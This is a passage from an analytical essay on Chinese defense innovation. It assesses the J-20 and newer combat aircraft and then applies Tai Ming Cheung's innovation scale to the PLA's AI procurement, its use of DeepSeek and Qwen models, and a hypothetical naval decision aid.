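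Cheung also measured success differently from Gilli and Gilli. He mostly asked how far China had come since the 1990s and how it compared with regional and global competitors, while they asked whether it had matched the best American fighter. The J-20 was a great advance on anything China had built before, even if it was worse than the F-22.

### The forecast and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

In 2011 China was aiming to catch up by 2020. Cheung thought it might do so in a few areas, but that the defense economy as a whole would need another decade or more, until at least about 2030, to master radical innovation. It is too soon to say whether he was right.

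Cheung's forecast for the lower categories was somewhat too optimistic. He had expected China to master them by the mid- to late 2010s, but in 2018 he still found mostly advanced imitation. In 2019, he and his colleagues reported that incremental innovation and joint development with foreign partners were becoming more common in shipbuilding and aviation. They called the DF-21 anti-ship missile the prime example of architectural innovation.

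Cheung was better at predicting where the exceptions would appear. In 2010 he saw signs of a concentrated drive for breakthroughs in long-range precision missiles. Trimble writes in *Has China Caught Up To U.S. Fighter Engine Technology?* that China has since deployed an air-to-air missile with a longer range than Raytheon's most advanced one, and has beaten the United States to fielding a maneuvering hypersonic weapon. The hypersonic weapon is important evidence because even China's nuclear weapons and early strategic missiles had followed American and Soviet ones.

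Two new Chinese combat aircraft that appeared in public in December 2024 are harder to judge. They are the Chengdu J-36 and a Shenyang design that analysts call the J-XX or J-XDS. The Strategist's *Something old, something new* (2025) argues that they should end the idea that China only copies the West. They do show that Chinese companies can design unfamiliar airframes. But pictures reveal little about the aircraft's engines, sensors or software, which were also the main unknowns when the J-20 appeared in 2011.

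China's other recent aircraft fall at several points on the scale. The KJ-600 radar plane copies the layout of the American E-2 Hawkeye, down to having a moving rudder on only one of its two inboard tail fins. Unless its electronics are much more original, it is an imitation. The H-6K is a Soviet bomber design from the 1950s with a new forward fuselage, newer Russian engines and modern radar, which makes it a creative adaptation or close to it. The WZ-9 drone carries two large radars in separate fuselages, an arrangement found nowhere else, and looks like at least an architectural innovation.

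The Strategist presents engineers' experience as a greater concern than any single aircraft. An engineer who joined Chengdu in the late 1990s could have worked on four new combat aircraft: the JF-17, J-10, J-20 and J-36. An American counterpart might have seen one through from start to service. If experience is what copiers lack, the gap that Gilli and Gilli described in 2019 should be narrowing, because Chinese engineers have been gaining experience quickly. Andrea Gilli told Gady that such experience is lost quickly when companies stop using it.

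China has also been removing some of the most experienced people in its weapons industry. In March 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences took Yang Wei, the J-20's chief designer, off its online roster. Caixin's *Chief Designer of China’s J-20 Stealth Fighter Disappears From Elite Academic Roster* (2026) linked his removal to a widening anticorruption campaign in the defense industry. Morris, Gao and Cheng report in *PLA Watch #18* (2026) that the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed three specialists in radar, nuclear engineering and missile guidance the same month. On March 25, Tan Ruisong, a former chairman of AVIC, received a death sentence with a two-year reprieve in a case that included bribery, embezzlement and insider trading.

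In August, Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026) reported that two successive heads of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission had also lost their places in the academies, without an official announcement. The armed forces created the Science and Technology Commission in 2016 to manage their most advanced research. In 2019, Cheung and colleagues described its creation as part of a clear commitment to original, higher-end work.

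The 2018 account treats the attention of top leaders as a benefit to the industry. The removals complicate that view, because leaders who can force through a program can also remove the people running it. Morris and colleagues think that targeted investigations might improve coordination between institutions, but that a broad or lasting crackdown could break up the expertise that new weapons depend on.

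We can't tell from the aircraft seen in December 2024 which of these is happening. Cheung estimated in 2014 that a Chinese combat aircraft takes 15 to 20 years to go from research to production, so most of the work on the new designs probably came before the removals. Any damage is more likely to show in the 2030s, when Cheung expected the industry to be mastering radical innovation.

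## Applying the framework to artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) changes much faster than Chinese combat aircraft, which take so long to develop that analysts can revise their judgment of one several times before it enters service. Cheung has written little about AI and does not appear to have placed any Chinese military AI on his scale. But at least one other researcher has applied part of the framework to AI, and there is now enough evidence to try the rest.

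### How AI entered the work

IGCC's July 2016 conference on US-China competition in defense technology included a paper on AI. *Best Frenemies Forever* (Alderman and Ray 2017) summarized that paper, which became a chapter of the conference book, *The Gathering Pacific Storm*, in 2018.

They did not use Cheung's scale. They listed six ways in which China was pursuing AI: domestic research, academic exchanges, cross-border research investment, purchases of foreign companies, recruitment of experts, and espionage, though they thought it unclear whether China was spying on American AI companies. These are ways of acquiring technology, and knowing which one China used is little help in judging how new the result is. A Chinese company that buys a foreign laboratory might copy its products or go on to invent better ones.

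Alderman and Ray also described Chinese and American companies and universities as closely intertwined in AI research. This makes it harder to apply the lower part of Cheung's scale, where an analyst must be able to identify a foreign original.

The IGCC project listed 17 topics for its 2016 training workshop, none of them AI. The closest was a talk by Cheung on high-performance computing. In spring 2018, a workshop for eleven specialists included a session on Chinese civilian and defense approaches to AI. *Understanding China's Efforts to Becoming a Global Defense Science, Technology, and Innovation* gives the session's title but not its content.

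In his later work, Cheung mostly mentions AI as one technology among several. According to IGCC's summary of his 2022 book *Innovate to Dominate*, he was studying the "techno-security" domain, where national security, innovation and economic development meet. A review by NIICE, a research institute in Nepal, lists AI among the critical technologies in which China aims to close the gap with the West.

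In *The Decisive Decade* (2023), Cheung and Mahnken named AI, quantum technology and biotechnology among the fields where China might claim leadership. They left open whether technological change in the coming years will be mainly incremental or radical, which matters more for the scale. They thought China's centralized system was good at catching up quickly and at risky, early-stage work, while the American system suited routine development. If AI advances mostly through small improvements, then by their reasoning the United States has the advantage. No statement by Cheung from 2025 or 2026 that settles the question has turned up.

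Elsa Kania, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, came closest to applying the framework. In *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation*, Kania (2018) judged that the PLA was starting to move from speculation about AI and quantum technology to experimentation and, in some cases, initial implementation, which are Mahnken's three phases. Her later article, *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, lists the 2011 framework in its bibliography. In the 2018 brief she called AI potentially disruptive but did not grade any Chinese system for novelty.

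### Catalysts and inputs

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a victory that Kania thought had helped persuade China's leaders of AI's importance. Within weeks, PLA strategists were discussing what the match meant for military command. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). According to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Xi Jinping also told the PLA that year to speed up "intelligentization", the PLA's term for building AI and related technologies into its forces and operations.

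This sequence, a shift in technology followed by support from the top leader, fits Cheung's catalytic factors well. There is now also evidence of a perceived threat. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reported on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, which found that military researchers feared American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles. Fear for the regime's survival had driven the original nuclear program. But published studies are weaker evidence than a leadership decision, and researchers who want funding have a reason to stress the danger.

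The most important technical inputs are chips and models. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, a Reuters investigation (Baptista and Potkin, 2025; also carried by the Taipei Times, 2025), reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found 35 patent applications from the previous two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, all by academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven other universities with defense ties. Washington had banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022. The same institutions filed 15 patents that cited Huawei's Ascend chips.

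Reuters could not tell whether the institutions had obtained the Nvidia chips before the ban. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation (not Tai Ming Cheung) told the agency that the PLA was increasingly using contractors that claimed to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not independently confirm this.

Like the Russian engines in the J-10, American chips are foreign parts that Chinese industry has struggled to match. But a fighter needs spare engines for as long as it flies, whereas a company can train a model on American chips and then run it on Chinese ones. A cutoff would therefore hinder the development of new Chinese models more than the use of existing ones.

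The models themselves are Chinese. Baptista and Potkin saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives described more uses. They cited records in which the PLA sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a short news summary. The committees' chairmen want tighter limits on Chinese models in the United States, which gives them a reason to emphasize military links.

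In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest American ones but led among models that anyone can download. According to the same news summary, the PLA has explored running several Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi, on isolated internal networks.

### Suppliers, doctrine and organization

Cheung and Kania differ over the role of private companies. In 2018 Kania called the private sector the main engine of Chinese AI, while in 2023 Cheung and Mahnken expected private firms to remain secondary in the techno-security system for the long term. Both can be right, because Cheung and Mahnken were describing a system in which state corporations build the ships and aircraft. For example, the P60, a military support vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025, runs on a model from the private company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's role is secondary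 because Norinco makes the vehicle, but its model is probably the newest part.

A 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, describes how incentives, certifications and procurement platforms turn commercial firms, such as the robot maker Unitree, into PLA suppliers. This military-civil fusion makes a defense contractor's past record less useful for judging its new products. An aircraft maker's record is a fair guide to its next aircraft, but Norinco's experience with armored vehicles tells analysts little about the quality of software it gets from another company.

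*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes multi-domain precision warfare, a concept in PLA doctrine in which AI helps find weak points in an opponent's forces so that the PLA can strike them. The paper also reports that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The same software could change how armies fight in quite different ways, because a force that distrusts its officers may use it to control them more closely, while another might use it to let them act on their own.

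Changes in organization are harder to see. In 2018 Kania reported that the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission was trying to encourage disruptive work by imitating DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. But creating such a body does not show that combat units have changed. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces.

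### What the PLA has asked for

The most detailed public evidence comes from the PLA's procurement requests. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They picked these out of a larger set of procurement documents using keywords and an OpenAI model, which also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They mostly left robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites for later studies.

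They found requests in every domain of warfare. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others were for detecting submarines, where the United States has a large advantage. Most targeting requests were for help in finding, identifying and tracking objects, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. The PLA also wanted a library of fake video and audio in at least ten languages.

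Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines only three to six months away. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was experimenting and did not expect every project to succeed. Much of this work therefore fits Mahnken's experimentation phase, which Kania had seen the PLA entering in 2018. The study does not establish how much of the work had moved beyond that phase, because it did not cover classified documents or measure adoption.

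Some requests were very exact, such as one for cameras that could identify a person from the side of the face with up to 97 percent accuracy. By contrast, Cheung and Mahnken had complained that PLA contracts for complex weapons could be one or two pages long and usually left quality and schedules undefined. If the final AI contracts are as exact as the requests, the PLA has improved one of the process factors in Cheung's 2018 account, at least for small purchases, although cameras are much easier to specify than fighter aircraft.

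The figure of 9,000 is broad because the researchers counted anything that might support AI, including data collection and suitable hardware, and included some doubtful cases. The requests were aimed especially at companies that had not worked with the PLA before, so relying on them probably makes new suppliers look more important than they are. Even so, many requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which would exclude the youngest firms. The results are hard to check because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

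Baptista and Potkin describe a much bolder claim by researchers at Xian Technological University, who reported that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers thought the same task would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. The comparison looks doubtful because the planners would have to finish a scenario about every 17 seconds for two days without a break. The system's reported speed, more than 200 scenarios a second, also suggests that ordinary simulation software probably did most of the assessment, rather than DeepSeek.

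### Grading a decision aid

The following example is hypothetical and does not describe a known PLA system. Suppose a naval headquarters wants software to help its staff track foreign ships. A contractor downloads a commercial Chinese model and trains it further on military reports. The contractor connects the model to satellite images, ship-tracking signals and an existing program that recognizes targets. The finished product updates a map, answers the staff's questions and drafts plans for the commander.

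| What the analyst grades | Likely grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| **The commercial model** | Incremental innovation, if the company improved its own earlier model | A fundamentally new kind of model could be component innovation; a close copy of a foreign one would be imitation |
| **The decision aid** | Architectural innovation, because it links existing parts in a new way | If the contractor reworked a foreign design, such as the American Maven Smart System, it would be creative adaptation |
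| **The way the headquarters fights** | Little or no military innovation, if the staff do the same work faster | New doctrine or a new chain of command would be military innovation, and might be disruptive |

An analyst who gave the whole project one grade would have to choose between these answers. The analyst might choose "radical" if the model was highly capable, even if the officers used it only to write their usual reports.

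If the contractor replaces the model with a newer one six months later, the change could count as modular innovation, one step below the top of the scale, because a component has changed and the overall design has not. Cheung associated that category with an advanced laboratory, but here the laboratory belongs to a commercial company, and the contractor may have needed only a few weeks of testing. Connecting the first model to military data was probably harder, yet it ranks lower on the scale.

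### Where AI strains the scale

Cheung developed the scale mainly by studying weapons such as aircraft, ships and missiles. Analysts can compare a fighter's design with earlier ones, but a decision aid may look the same after its developers have replaced most of its software. Cheung had also found that four major Chinese weapons programs, including the J-20, took 11 to 18 years from start to deployment. The PLA wanted many of its AI projects within six months, so a careful grade could be out of date by the time an analyst published it.

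Software also spreads more easily than weapons. Gilli and Gilli stressed the machine tools and practical skills needed to copy weapons, but anyone who downloads an open model has an exact working copy without either. Their argument applies better to training a leading model or making the chips for it. It may also apply to using a model in war, since headquarters staff have to learn when to trust the software and what to do if an enemy feeds it false information.

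The imitation categories also fit poorly, because they usually compare a product with a foreign original. A PLA contractor that installs DeepSeek unchanged has done about as much original work as a factory copying a Soviet fighter, but it has copied a Chinese product, and the scale has no obvious place for this. Grading the contractor and the model's developer separately would help, though it would still not show what the armed forces had gained.

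Procurement notices for AI systems may describe in detail what the PLA wants without showing that anyone has built it. Baptista and Potkin, for example, could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. With the J-20, by contrast, analysts had photographs of the aircraft but had to guess what was inside it.

### What the other lenses add

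The scale is the weakest part of the framework for AI, but the other lenses still help an analyst avoid treating evidence about one part of a system as evidence about all of it. For example, a tender for servers that can run Qwen is good evidence about inputs but weak evidence about doctrine. Xi's instruction to speed up intelligentization shows support from the top, but it does not show that a brigade has changed how it plans an attack.

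The process lens is probably the most useful because it suggests what to look for next. For the naval decision aid, the equivalents of Mahnken's signs of implementation might be a permanent post for the officer who runs it and written rules on who may approve a strike it recommends. Analysts could also look for repeat orders. Several headquarters buying the same system again, with larger budgets, would be better evidence of adoption than many more requests for prototypes.
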